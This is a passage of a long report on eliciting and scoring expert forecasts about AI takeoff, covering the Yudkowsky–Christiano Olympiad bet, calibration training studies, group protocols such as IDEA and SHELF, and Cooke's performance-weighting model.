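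Usually, more than one distribution over *d* and *q* can reproduce the same forecasts, and the method generally returns the one closest to the computer's starting point. Two analysts who use different starting points could therefore attribute different beliefs about *q* to the same expert.

Sometimes no distribution over the model's parameters fits an expert's forecasts. An expert might be sure that two doublings will take 16 months, four will take 25, and six will take 60 because chips run short. The third and fourth doublings then take 9 months, against 16 for the first two, which requires *q* = 0.75. The fifth and sixth take 35 months, against 9 for the two before them, which requires a *q* of about 2. In such cases, Cooke advises revising the model rather than the expert's forecast. Either way, organisers score the forecasts of *T*₂, *T*₄ and *T*₆, and so judge the model's parameters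 only by the dates they imply.

### Averaging experts who disagree about causes

When experts with different causal models have answered the same question, organisers usually want to combine their answers into one forecast. Keith (1996) argued in *When is it appropriate to combine expert judgments?* that this can be a mistake. PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency, summarises the argument as saying that it is safe to average experts' estimates of a parameter in a model they share, but not to average models that have nothing in common. PBL also warns that the share of experts who hold a view is not the probability that the view is correct.

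Suppose an expert who expects a software-driven takeoff gives a 50% chance that takeoff will last less than a year, and an economist who studies how firms adopt technology gives 2%. The average is 26%. If the organisers invite two more experts who share the first expert's view and also give 50%, the average rises to 38% without any new evidence about AI.

The risk analysts Granger Morgan and Max Henrion similarly recommended presenting every viewpoint if the experts can't resolve their differences. In his reply, Cooke agrees that organisers should preserve and report the individual opinions, and thinks that experts ought to disagree while the science is unfinished. But decision-makers often need a single distribution. In a joint US and European study of nuclear accidents, each of nine panels, with four to ten experts per panel, covered one stage of an accident, and the results of one stage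 fed into the next. Analysing every combination of one expert from each panel would have required about 67 million separate analyses.

PBL's guidance says that weighting experts is valid only if the weights reflect their competence, and that there is no good way to measure it. Cooke and Goossens disagree in *TU Delft Expert Judgment Data Base*. Organisers can ask experts questions from their field whose answers will become known, and score a combined forecast on those questions just as they score each expert's.

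This reply seems largely right for probabilities of observable events. Averaging 50% and 2% produces a forecast of one event, which can be scored like any other even if the experts hold different theories of AI. But the tests count only to the extent that their questions resemble the real one, and nobody has test questions about past takeoffs. Keith's objection also still holds when a government wants to know what to do. The 26% average doesn't show whether limiting chip sales would slow a takeoff, because the two experts would answer that question differently and for different reasons.

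### What a shared score can test

In the simplest case, both experts give a probability for the same observable outcome. Suppose the believer in software-driven takeoff gives a 60% chance that the Epoch Capabilities Index will rise by more than 20 points in 2027, and the economist gives 15%. If the index rises that much, the evidence favours the first expert by 4 to 1. If it doesn't, the evidence favours the economist by about 2 to 1. The score tests the experts' probabilities directly but their causal models only indirectly. For example, the index might rise because a company bought far more chips than anyone expected, and the first expert would then score well even though the mechanism in their theory didn't cause the rise.

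Earthquake scientists have run a large experiment of this kind. The Regional Earthquake Likelihood Models group, or RELM, invited researchers to forecast earthquakes in California from 2006 to 2010. Some worked from the locations of past small earthquakes, others from known faults or from the measured stretching of the Earth's crust. The organisers divided California and its surroundings into about 7,700 map cells, each a tenth of a degree across. Researchers had to state how many earthquakes of magnitude 4.95 or more they expected in each cell they covered. If a forecaster expected *λ* earthquakes in a cell and *n* occurred, the log score for that cell was

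*n* ln *λ* − *λ* − ln *n*!

A forecaster who expected 0.01 earthquakes in a cell scored about 2.3 nats higher than one who expected 0.001 if an earthquake occurred there, and 0.009 nats lower if none did. Cells without earthquakes were scored too, so nobody could gain by predicting earthquakes everywhere.

Zechar, Schorlemmer and colleagues (2013), in *Regional Earthquake Likelihood Models I*, found that the best forecast came from smoothing the locations of past earthquakes, including very small ones. The comparison didn't require anyone to agree about what causes earthquakes. But even with thousands of cells, it produced little independent evidence. Only 31 earthquakes qualified, and Lee, Turcotte and colleagues (2011) linked 16 of them to a single large one in northern Mexico.

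Takeoff forecasters could fill in a similar grid, with levels of a capability index as rows and quarters of a year as columns. The grid would stop people from choosing only the questions that suit their theory, but it would help less if their forecasts agreed for a long time before diverging. The two experts who disagreed about *q* both expected two doublings to take 16 months, so scoring that date can't separate them, however precisely anyone measures it. Their only other forecast is for the fourth doubling, which one expects after 25 months and the other after 41. To get an answer sooner, organisers have to ask about something on which the two causal models already differ, such as how much a research team slows down when a company halves its chips.

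Conditional forecasts raise a different problem, because one expert may think the condition is very unlikely to be met. Take the question "If a company builds a superhuman AI researcher before 2030, will AI that beats top experts at nearly everything follow within a year?" Suppose an enthusiast gives the condition a 70% chance and answers 80%, while a sceptic gives it 2% and, without much thought, answers 50%. If no company builds such an AI in time, the question is void and the sceptic gets no credit for having been right. Scoring the condition as well would fix this. The result would then favour the sceptic by 98 to 30, or about 3.3 to 1, if the condition was not met, and the enthusiast by 35 to 1 if it was. The follow-up question would still be a poor test of the sceptic, who had little reason to think carefully about what would follow from something they considered so unlikely.

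Two experts may also agree on how fast a benchmark score will rise but disagree about what it shows. In an analysis of a 2025 forecasting survey, Epoch AI calls this a crucial difference between Lifland and Erdil. Erdil's longer timelines need not come from expecting slower benchmark progress, because a person can expect rapid progress and still think that benchmarks measure little of what matters. In the survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 scored about as well as people who expected it later.

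Epoch AI points out that the tasks in RE-Bench, a test of machine learning research, are tidy, give quick feedback and rarely require several things at once, whereas real AI research can involve millions of lines of code. Success on the benchmark may therefore not carry over to real research, and scoring forecasts of RE-Bench results can show only whether Lifland or Erdil predicts those results better. To test their disagreement about what the results imply for real research, organisers also need forecasts of a second outcome, conditional on the first. They could ask whether, if AI beats the best human score by a stated margin in 2027, a named company will employ fewer researchers two years later. Someone who trusts benchmarks should give this a higher probability than someone who doesn't.

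Forecasts that assume no deliberate slowdown are hard to score. Christiano's November 2026 forecast assumed that nobody would slow down, and Mowshowitz notes that timelines will lengthen if companies or governments limit the pace of progress. Organisers could void the question if a slowdown happens, but a slowdown is most likely when progress is fast, so voiding would tend to exclude the cases of fast progress from scoring.

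Suppose an expert thinks there is a 40% chance that AI would take off quickly if nobody intervened. The expert also thinks governments would intervene in 75% of those cases and in 10% of the others. The probability of no intervention is then 0.4 × 0.25 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 64%, and the probability of a fast takeoff given no intervention is 0.10/0.64 = 16%. If intervention voids the question, the expert gets the best expected score by reporting 16%. Reporting 40%, their answer to what would happen if nobody intervened, will make them look overconfident. Forecasts of what would have happened without an intervention that did occur can't be scored, because nobody observes that outcome.

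Organisers can instead ask forecasters to account for the possibility of a slowdown. The forecast can then always be scored, but the score will reflect political judgement as well as knowledge of AI.

### The Yudkowsky–Christiano bet

In autumn 2021, Christiano argued about takeoff in writing with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Christiano expected a slow takeoff, while Yudkowsky thought the economy might show little sign of a takeoff before it happened.

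Christiano and Yudkowsky first looked for evidence in the past. In a conversation that they and Cotra published as a transcript, Christiano asked Yudkowsky whether he had a prediction for how the strength of chess programs had risen over time, and whether neural networks had caused a noticeable jump in the graph. Both men would have to accept the historical record on this question.

Bets on the future proved harder to find. Yudkowsky named several events that seemed more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, including ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year, $10 trillion spent on training one AI model, and the world economy doubling within a four-year period before the world ends. Christiano didn't expect many programmers to earn that much either, and thought a $10 trillion training run would come only after humanity had faced the main danger from AI.

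Economic growth was closer to the real disagreement. In the comments under *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano offered a 25% chance of four consecutive years of growth above 10% before 2045, driven by automation. Four such years would expand the economy by at least 46%, well short of a doubling. But Yudkowsky could win early only if the world looked likely to end before four such years could happen. Christiano called the arrangement "kind of unsatisfying", since the bet wouldn't pay out until just before the end. He also looked for events that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, but found no clean disagreement that would resolve in time.

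Christiano and Yudkowsky settled on mathematics. The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest for school students, with six problems and an average of 90 minutes per problem. In early 2022, Christiano recorded the question in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. It was whether an AI built before one of the Olympiads from 2022 to 2025 would be able to win gold under contest conditions. Christiano gave this a probability of 8% and Yudkowsky at least 16%, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16%. Christiano also gave 4% to an AI solving the hardest problem, identified by a rule that usually picked the sixth. Yudkowsky gave no probability for that.

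The question still failed Howard's test after some revision. In a comment on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano explained that he and Yudkowsky had both at some point spoken of the end of 2025, while the final terms required an AI built before the contest. An AI that first became good enough in October 2025 would have counted under the first wording but not the second. The bet also borrowed conditions from a public challenge that required the AI to be open source. Yudkowsky had objected to that requirement because it would rule out an AI that could do the work.

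In July 2025, AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, neither of them open source, reached gold. One reader thought at first that the result didn't yet meet the terms, but Christiano later confirmed that it did, and the market resolved yes.

| Forecast for gold | Brier penalty | Log penalty (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano, 8% | 0.85 | 2.53 |
| Yudkowsky, 16% | 0.71 | 1.83 |
| A reader, 30% | 0.49 | 1.20 |

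Yudkowsky had given the outcome twice the probability that Christiano did, so his log score was one bit (0.69 nats) higher. If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have scored about an eighth of a bit higher. Both thought gold unlikely, and the reader who posted 30% under the announcement scored higher than either. Christiano had invited Yudkowsky to state a higher probability beforehand if a win should count for more. Both AI systems failed to solve the sixth problem, which supports Christiano's low figure for the hardest problem but doesn't affect the comparison, because Yudkowsky hadn't given a probability for it.

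The bet is unusual because Christiano wrote down in advance how losing it would change two forecasts. The chance of a hard (abrupt) takeoff would rise from 30% to about 50%, and the chance of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%. The first change implies that an AI gold was about 2.3 times as likely if takeoff was going to be hard as if it was not. Given the 8% chance of gold, four Olympiads without an AI gold should have lowered the 30% only to about 28%. These numbers depend on Christiano's causal model. Someone who saw no connection between school mathematics and takeoff could accept the score without changing their view of takeoff.

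Christiano thought the result would be weak evidence on several parts of the disagreement. Few people had worked on getting computers to prove theorems, so a jump there wouldn't show that progress also jumps in crowded fields. Proving theorems had little economic value, so the result wouldn't test whether investors would spend heavily on AI before it became dangerous. Another commenter thought a factor of two was much too strong and suggested multiplying Yudkowsky's weight by about 1.05 instead. Christiano partly agreed. He and Yudkowsky had each thought about the Olympiad for a few hours, so the bet compared their quick guesses more than their theories of intelligence.

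A former jury member of a similar contest pointed out another weakness in the bet. In some years, special-purpose programs for geometry and equations might have won gold without any general ability. In 2015, such a program might have scored 35 of 42 points. The systems that won gold in 2025 were language models, so the result was better evidence about general AI than the bet required.

The result is weak evidence for sudden jumps, however. A forum comment, *LLM Gold on the IMO was predictable using METR HCAST extrapolation*, argues that extrapolating a steady trend could have predicted it. OpenAI's o3 model could complete 20-minute tasks 80% of the time. Three doublings in the nine months after its development would bring that to 160 minutes, more than the Olympiad's 90 minutes per problem. The argument is weak because the doubling time was chosen after the result was known, but it shows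 that gradual progress could also have produced the gold medals. Both views of takeoff allowed the event on which Yudkowsky won the bet, and the one-bit difference reflects that.

### Experts who reject the milestones

Some experts can't say how long takeoff will last because they don't accept that it has a beginning or an end. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *AGI is not a milestone* (2025) that AI won't have sudden effects when it reaches any particular level of capability. They contrasted AI with nuclear weapons, whose first test was an unmistakable event with immediate consequences. They argued that AI takes effect as companies find uses for it and change how they work, which happens at a human pace.

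Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan developed the position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They now describe AI as transformative, expect its abilities to keep growing quickly, and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. But they think that how fast society feels the effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on AI's abilities, and they do not assume that automated research leads to superintelligence.

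They therefore can't be scored on a question about the number of months from human-level AI to superintelligence. They could decline to answer, or give a very long duration that the organisers would misread as a forecast of slow technical progress. Mowshowitz partly agrees about the starting point, since recursive self-improvement doesn't begin at an exact minute, but still finds it useful to speak of a time when it has clearly begun. Organisers don't have to settle this, because a person can forecast whether a named company will dismiss most of its software engineers by 2029 without accepting that the event marks a starting point.

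*AI 2027* and its critics could probably agree on several observables of this kind, though some would separate them better than others. Both expect benchmark scores to keep rising, so another year of high scores would do little to show which is right. AI companies' revenue is easy to measure and doesn't depend on anyone's definition of intelligence. But it would be hard to interpret, because it could rise quickly either if a takeoff were approaching or if firms were adopting ordinary software faster than expected.

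The delay between AI being able to do a task and firms relying on it is closer to what the experts disagree about. Organisers could choose ten office tasks, record when AI first does each as well as a trained worker at lower cost, and measure how long it then takes for half of large firms to rely on AI for that task. If human and organisational change sets the pace, the delay should stay at several years even as AI improves. Someone who expects superhuman AI to reorganise firms by itself should expect the delay to shrink sharply, but perhaps only after such AI exists, in which case the two forecasts would again agree until then.

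Open-ended tasks, where AI performs worst, might provide an earlier test. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan see a widening gap between AI's performance on these tasks and on tasks with checkable answers. The scenario in *AI 2027* requires that gap to close, at least within AI research, because a superhuman AI researcher must choose and interpret experiments as well as write code. Both groups could therefore forecast how often an AI's research proposals will beat those of experienced researchers in 2028. They would have to agree on a judge they trust before seeing the results.

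## Experiments on calibration training and group discussion

Two experts who answer the same well-written question may still give different numbers for reasons unrelated to AI. One may say 90% about anything that seems likely, while the other rarely goes above 70%. Calibration training can reduce such differences. Psychologists have tested both calibration training and group discussion, mostly on questions about general knowledge and world politics.

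### Ranges that are too narrow

Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa of Harvard started this line of research with a 1969 draft, *A progress report on the training of probability assessors*. They asked students to estimate several percentiles for quantities they didn't know. The 1st and 99th percentiles should enclose 98% of the true values. *Calibration of Probabilities*, a 1976 review by Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, reports that 46% fell outside that range in the first group that gave those percentiles. Another group gave values they would find "astonishingly" low or high, and 38% of the true values fell outside those.

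Alpert and Raiffa then gave feedback to three more groups, about 230 students in all. Each student answered ten questions, received a long report that gave the results and urged them to set their extreme values further apart, and then answered ten new questions.

| Share of true values | Before feedback | After feedback | Perfect calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the 98% range, first two groups | 39% | 23% | 2% |
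| Outside the 98% range, third group | 21% | 9% | 2% |
| Inside the middle 50% range, first two groups | 33% | 44% | 50% |
| Inside the middle 50% range, third group | 36% | 43% | 50% |

One round of feedback roughly halved the misses, but there were still several times too many. Longer training sometimes helped further. In a study with 22 students, the share of true values outside the 98% range fell from 39% to 12% over four sessions. Telling everyone to widen their ranges isn't enough, because the size of the error varied a lot between questions and between people, as Alpert and Raiffa noted in a passage quoted in *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50 subjective probability ranges* (2025).

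The form of the question can matter as much as training. Lichtenstein and colleagues describe an experiment in which 34% of true values fell outside people's 98% ranges when they gave percentiles. Only 5% fell outside when other people gave the probability that the quantity was above each of five stated values. The groups had only seven to nine people each, and participants may have picked up clues to the answer from the stated values. Still, organisers could try asking for the chance that takeoff lasts less than six months, one year or three years, instead of percentiles.

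*Do Belief Distributions Reduce Overconfidence?* (Hu and Simmons, 2019) reports ten studies in which people predicted sports results or other participants' preferences. Those who first spread probability over all the possible outcomes usually became more overconfident in their prediction. Hu and Simmons had expected the opposite, and think the exercise reinforced what people already believed.

### How far the training carries over

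Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Training for calibration*, tested much longer training. People answered 200 questions per session, gave a probability for each answer, and received detailed feedback on their calibration. One group had eleven sessions, but almost all the improvement came right after the first round of feedback. A second group had three sessions and showed the same pattern. The training helped modestly with several related tasks and not at all with two others. About a third of the participants seemed to use probabilities well on some tasks before the training.

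Lichtenstein and Fischhoff retested some of the same people three months to a year later. In *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?* (1980), they compared 15 of them with 12 untrained people and eight researchers who had studied overconfidence, including themselves. Everyone answered the same 500 two-choice general-knowledge questions.

| Average result | Untrained | Trained | Researchers |
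|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence minus share correct, in percentage points | +5.7 | −2.9 | −6.8 |
| Share correct when 100% confident | 85% | 96% | 97% |
| Rise in confidence when accuracy rises 10 points, from hard to easy questions | 3.7 points | 3.0 points | 6.0 points |

The trained group had the best calibration overall, but they were no better than untrained people at adjusting their confidence to the difficulty of the question. They may have done well partly because the test happened to be about as hard as the one they had trained on, since they got 67% right on both. The researchers had overcorrected for the overconfidence they knew about from the literature.

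Kelly and Mandel found a similar problem in professional analysts. *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments* (2024) reports on 70 Canadian intelligence analysts who took a commercial online course of three to four hours. The course taught them to start with very wide ranges, to imagine that their answer was wrong and explain why, and to test their confidence against a bet. For example, someone who is 80% confident should be indifferent between winning $1,000 if they are right and winning it on a wheel that pays out 80% of the time. If they prefer the wheel, they should lower their confidence.

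Before and after the course, the analysts gave 90% ranges for the populations of 20 cities and answered 20 true-or-false questions about which of two cities was larger. Their ranges were much too narrow at first, and the course reduced this overconfidence by 1.17 standard deviations. They were underconfident on the true-or-false questions at first, and the course increased this underconfidence by 0.37 standard deviations. Analysts who improved most on one task didn't tend to improve on the other. The study had no untrained comparison group, but practice alone wouldn't obviously improve calibration on one task and worsen it on the other. Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course mainly made analysts less confident, whether or not they had been overconfident.

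Such a course could therefore help an expert who is sure that takeoff will last between four and six months, but it could harm one whose range is already too wide.

### Training in a forecasting tournament

The Good Judgment Project tested how training affects forecasts of real events. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the project's first two years, when volunteers forecast 199 events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. In the first year, the researchers randomly assigned 1,593 people to nine groups that differed in training and in how much contact forecasters had with each other.

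The training took about 45 minutes. It taught forecasters to find a set of similar past cases (a reference class) and to start from how often the event happened in those cases (the base rate). They also learned to average estimates from polls, statistical models and expert panels, to extend trends, and to watch for overconfidence. Later versions covered how far to move a forecast when new evidence arrives. A separate course in the first year taught people to imagine more possible futures and lay them out in decision trees.

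The table gives average Brier scores for forecasts made in the middle two weeks of questions that stayed open for at least a month. Mellers and colleagues add up the penalties for every possible answer, so a yes-or-no forecast of 50% scores 0.5, twice its score under the formula used earlier.

| How forecasters worked | No training | Probability training |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, year 1 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
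| Alone, but shown other people's forecasts, year 1 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| In a team, year 1 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Alone, year 2 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| In a team, year 2 | 0.32 | 0.28 |

The benefit of training lasted through all four years of the tournament, according to *Developing expert political judgment* (2016). The training never took more than an hour. Trained forecasters' Brier scores were better than untrained forecasters' by 10%, 12%, 6% and 7% in successive years. Each comparison included between 213 and 399 people, all of whom had answered more than 30 questions that year.

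Practice doesn't explain the whole difference. Trained and untrained people made about the same number of forecasts, and people who returned for another year were not significantly more accurate than newcomers. Those who revised their forecasts more often did better, and in the first year training led people to revise more. But Mellers and colleagues found that training still had an effect after controlling for the number of revisions and the date of the first forecast. People weren't randomly assigned to revise often, so frequent revisers may also have been more motivated or better informed.

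The effect of selection is harder to isolate. After the first year, the researchers put the 60 best forecasters into five teams of superforecasters. These teams scored 0.19 in the second year, against 0.28 for ordinary trained teams. They did not fall back towards the average, as they would have if they had just been lucky. But they also worked much harder, making 7.8 forecasts per question against 1.6 in ordinary teams. The researchers moved all 60 instead of leaving a random half in ordinary teams, so the gap of 0.09 combines ability, effort and the influence of good teammates. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015), which studied 743 of the project's forecasters, found that cognitive ability, political knowledge and open-mindedness also predicted accuracy.

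Tournament training improved calibration and also resolution, which is how well a forecaster separates events that will happen from events that won't. The 1980 training had done little to improve resolution. A likely reason is that the tournament course taught people how to arrive at a probability, while the earlier training only gave them feedback on the probabilities they had stated. In the fourth year, trained forecasters labelled their explanations with the principles they had used. Those who cited reference classes made more accurate forecasts, but those who cited the course's material on politics did not. People chose their own labels, so this is only suggestive evidence about which part of the training worked.

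### Discussion between two private estimates

Forecasters in Mellers and colleagues' first-year groups also gained from each other. Seeing the spread of other people's forecasts improved the scores in the table by only 0.01 or 0.02, while working in a team improved them by 0.06 or 0.07. Team members could exchange news articles and criticise each other's reasons, and those who wrote more comments were more accurate. The teams had also received extra training in teamwork, which may account for some of their improvement.

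These are averages of individual scores, and discussion can improve them without improving the combined forecast. Suppose two people put the chance of an event at 40% and 80%, and it happens. Under the simpler Brier formula, their penalties are 0.36 and 0.04, which average 0.20. The average of their forecasts, 60%, has a penalty of 0.16. If they talk and both move to 60%, their average penalty falls to 0.16, but the combined forecast is still 60%. Discussion improves the combined forecast only if it adds information or corrects errors that averaging would leave.

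The IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") follows the basic steps of an elicitation. Experts make private estimates, discuss everyone's anonymous answers, and make second private estimates, which are then combined mathematically, often by a simple average. In both rounds, each expert gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best estimate, and the probability that the truth lies between the lowest and highest values.

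Because experts choose their own confidence levels, the organisers first have to convert the ranges to a common level. Suppose an expert's best estimate for the length of takeoff is 20 months, with 60% confidence in a range of 10 to 40. The usual method multiplies the distance from the best estimate to each end of the range by 80/60, which gives an 80% range of about 7 to 47 months. This conversion is rough and can itself make ranges too narrow. For a bell-shaped distribution, the distances should grow by about 52%, not 33%.

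Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) tested the protocol in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*. They divided 76 people with varying expertise into eight groups, which forecast 14 quantities and events on the Great Barrier Reef. Once the outcomes were known, the groups' averages almost always proved better than individuals' answers, and answers after discussion were generally better than those before it. Everyone took part in both rounds, so some of the improvement may have come from having more time to think.

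In Delphi, an older method that RAND Corporation researchers developed in the 1950s, experts answer questionnaires separately and anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and sometimes its reasons, and answer again, often for several rounds. Anonymity prevents a famous researcher from dominating the group. But if the summary contains only numbers, it resembles the condition that helped least in the tournament, and experts may move towards the middle without learning why others disagree. Many versions of Delphi continue until the answers converge or stop changing, whereas IDEA has one revision and doesn't require agreement.

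SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, is designed to produce agreement. Experts first give private judgments, which a facilitator turns into probability distributions for the group to discuss. The group then agrees on one distribution that a rational, impartial observer might hold after hearing the whole discussion. The experts don't have to adopt it as their own belief.

A single agreed distribution would hide the differences between experts that organisers need for scoring. Organisers who use SHELF should therefore also keep and score each expert's private distribution. IDEA already produces a forecast from each expert before and after discussion, so organisers can score both and check whether discussion made each expert more accurate.

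### From general knowledge to takeoff

Calibration training on factual questions can plausibly help with forecasts that resolve soon. Perceptronics' *The Psychology of Confidence* describes three experiments in which people predicted elections, sports results and other events in the following month. Their confidence matched their accuracy about as well as it did on factual questions of similar difficulty. The same research found that warning people about overconfidence didn't reduce it, but asking them why their answer might be wrong did.

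No published experiment appears to have trained AI experts and compared their later forecasts about AI with those of an untrained group. If training had the same effect on AI experts as in the tournament's first year, organisers would need about 75 experts in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it. With the smaller effect of the third year, they would need about 190, each answering dozens of questions. Few elicitations about AI could recruit that many specialists.

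Even successful calibration training would give experts no feedback on their causal models. An expert can learn that the answers they are 80% sure of, on a topic like city populations, are right 65% of the time, but not whether AI can keep finding better algorithms without more chips. In *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, Stone and Opel (2000) found that feedback on people's calibration made them less overconfident but no better at telling true answers from false ones. Feedback about the subject itself made them better at telling true answers from false ones but more overconfident. Briefing takeoff forecasters on chips and algorithms could likewise improve their judgment while making them more overconfident.

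Base rates are the most promising part of the tournament training, but they are also the hardest part to apply to takeoff. AI Impacts found only two fast doublings of world output in about 12,000 years. That base rate implies about a 1 in 2,000 chance of another starting in any three-year period. Someone who expects a fast takeoff will reply that none of those years had machines that could do research. A sceptic might look instead at how slowly earlier technologies such as electricity spread through the economy. Choosing either reference class means assuming part of the causal model in dispute, and training can't show forecasters which one to choose.

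Forecasters can also be right to use a base rate and still score badly on a single question. In September 2011, forecasters in the tournament had to estimate the chance that a clash in the South or East China Sea would kill a civilian or a member of government forces by the end of the year. The best forecasters started at about 20%, the base rate for four months, and lowered their estimates as time passed. If the daily risk was constant, a 20% estimate would have fallen to about 4% with 20 days left. On 11 December, a Chinese fisherman killed a South Korean coast guard officer. Trained teams scored 1.44 on the question, worse than untrained people working alone, who scored 1.31.

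*A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) questions whether people should be trained to be calibrated when they don't learn the outcomes as they go. If 40 AI milestones all depend on whether AI research speeds up, an expert who gives each a 20% chance expects either nearly all or nearly none to happen. An organiser who checks calibration afterwards will see a large error either way, even if 20% was a reasonable judgment. Training the expert to match percentages to frequencies on unrelated trivia questions doesn't address this problem.

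The best argument for training is the more limited one that it can reduce disagreement caused by poor calibration. Suppose an enthusiast gives a fast takeoff 80% and a sceptic gives it 5%. On practice questions, the enthusiast's 80% answers come true 65% of the time and the sceptic's 5% answers come true 15% of the time. If both adjust their takeoff forecasts to match, the gap between them shrinks from 75 points to 50, and more of the remaining disagreement is about AI. Organisers can then spend the discussion on chips, algorithms and how companies adopt technology. Training also takes little time. *Efforts to Improve the Accuracy of Our Judgments*, from Open Philanthropy, describes how people can practise on hundreds of questions in a few hours.

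However, a smaller gap doesn't prove that the training worked. Kelly and Mandel's results suggest that a course may make everyone less confident, which would move both experts towards 50% even if they were well calibrated to begin with. To check, organisers can ask both experts, before and after the training, to forecast AI benchmarks and company decisions that resolve within a year. If the adjusted probabilities don't score better, there is little reason to apply the same adjustment to takeoff.

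## Weighting experts by their answers to test questions

Besides training experts to forecast better, organisers can test them and give more weight to those who do well, which is called performance weighting. The experts answer the questions of interest as well as seed questions, whose answers the organisers already know or will soon learn. The best-known method is the classical model, which Roger Cooke developed at Delft University of Technology in the 1980s. It is named after classical hypothesis testing because it treats an expert's percentiles as a hypothesis and tests them against the answers to the seed questions.

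### From three percentiles to a weight

Each expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for every question. These divide the possible answers into four bins, to which the expert has given probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. When the answers to the *N* seed questions are known, the organisers work out the share that fell in each bin, *s*₁ to *s*₄, and calculate

*G* = 2*N* [*s*₁ ln(*s*₁/0.05) + *s*₂ ln(*s*₂/0.45) + *s*₃ ln(*s*₃/0.45) + *s*₄ ln(*s*₄/0.05)].

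An empty bin adds nothing to *G*. *G* is zero if the shares match the stated probabilities and grows as they move apart. If an expert is perfectly calibrated and the questions are independent, *G* approximately follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. The calibration score is the probability that such an expert would get a *G* at least as large as the one observed. A score near zero means that chance alone would rarely produce so large a mismatch.

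The information score measures how concentrated an expert's distribution is. For each question, the organisers take the range from the lowest to the highest value that any expert gave, stretch it to include the true answer if they know it, and add 10% at each end. If the expert's four bins cover shares *r*₁ to *r*₄ of this range, the score is

*I* = 0.05 ln(0.05/*r*₁) + 0.45 ln(0.45/*r*₂) + 0.45 ln(0.45/*r*₃) + 0.05 ln(0.05/*r*₄),

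averaged over the questions. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, give examples on a scale from 0 to 100. Percentiles of 30, 50 and 70 score 0.55, and percentiles of 40, 50 and 60 score 1.14. But 15, 17 and 75 score 1.15 despite the wide range, because the expert put 45% of the probability between 15 and 17.

An expert's weight is proportional to

calibration score × information score,

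or zero if the calibration score is below a cut-off. The organisers try each expert's calibration score as the cut-off and keep the one whose combined forecast does best on the seed questions, measured by the same product. The combined forecast is the weighted average of the experts' distributions. In a variant called item weighting, the organisers use the information score for each question separately, so an expert who gives a wide range on one question counts for less there.

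Calibration affects the weights far more than information does. In 33 studies that Colson and Cooke (2017) examined in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, the best expert's calibration score was typically about 890,000 times the worst expert's. Information scores usually differ by a factor of a few, so experts gain little from giving overly narrow ranges.

Organisers could instead add up a proper score over the seed questions. *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model* (Cooke, 2013) argues against this with two imaginary weather forecasters. Both use ten different probabilities of rain, from 5% to 95%, and give each one on 100 days. The first is perfectly calibrated. For the second, it never rains after a forecast below 50% and always rains after a forecast above 50%. Their average Brier penalties are 0.17 and 0.08 (lower is better), so the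 badly calibrated forecaster gets the better score. That forecaster is also more useful to someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella. The classical model is instead suited to finding experts whose stated ranges others can take at face value.

The weights also encourage honesty less directly than a proper score does. In *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, Clemen (2008) asked whether experts have an incentive to report their beliefs on each question. Cooke's proof covers only their average probabilities over many questions.

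### Four misses in ten

Suppose an expert answers ten seed questions. Two answers fall below the 5th percentile and two above the 95th, and the other six split evenly around the medians. Then

*G* = 20 × (0.4 ln 4 + 0.6 ln ⅔) ≈ 6.2,

and the calibration score is about 0.10. The expert's 90% ranges caught only 60% of the answers, but the score is still above 0.05, the usual threshold for rejecting a hypothesis. With the same proportions on twenty questions, *G* doubles to 12.4 and the score falls to about 0.006.

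Weighting experts this way can change the combined forecast a lot. Suppose the overconfident expert's percentiles are typically 40, 50 and 60, while a colleague's are 30, 50 and 70. In ten questions, one true answer falls below the colleague's range and one falls above it, which gives the colleague a calibration score of 0.83, the highest possible with ten questions. The overconfident expert gets 20% of the weight. With twenty questions and the same proportions, the overconfident expert's weight falls to 2%.

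The chi-square formula is also inexact for so few questions. It gives a perfectly calibrated expert a 10% chance of a *G* this large on ten questions, but the actual chance is about 6%. Counting only misses gives a still lower chance, about one in eighty, as calculated earlier. The calibration score gives a higher one because it also tests the medians, and this expert's medians were fine.

Cooke simulated an expert for whom the true answers fall in the four bins 20%, 30%, 30% and 20% of the time in the long run. On ten seed questions, this expert has a 54% chance of scoring below 0.05 and a 14% chance of outscoring a perfectly calibrated colleague. On five questions, those chances are 36% and 24%. Milder overconfidence is much harder to detect. Even with fifty questions, scores can't reliably distinguish a perfectly calibrated expert from one whose 90% ranges contain 80% of the answers.

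Hanea and Nane therefore recommend at least 15 seed questions, rather than the eight to ten advised earlier, and warn against reading much into differences between respectable scores. In one of their examples, two experts give identical answers to ten questions, except that one expert's medians are exactly right on four. A true value equal to the median counts as falling below it, so this expert's calibration score is 0.39 and the other's is 0.83. Weights are still proportional to the scores, so the expert with the better medians would get about half as much weight as the other.

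### Testing the weights on fresh questions

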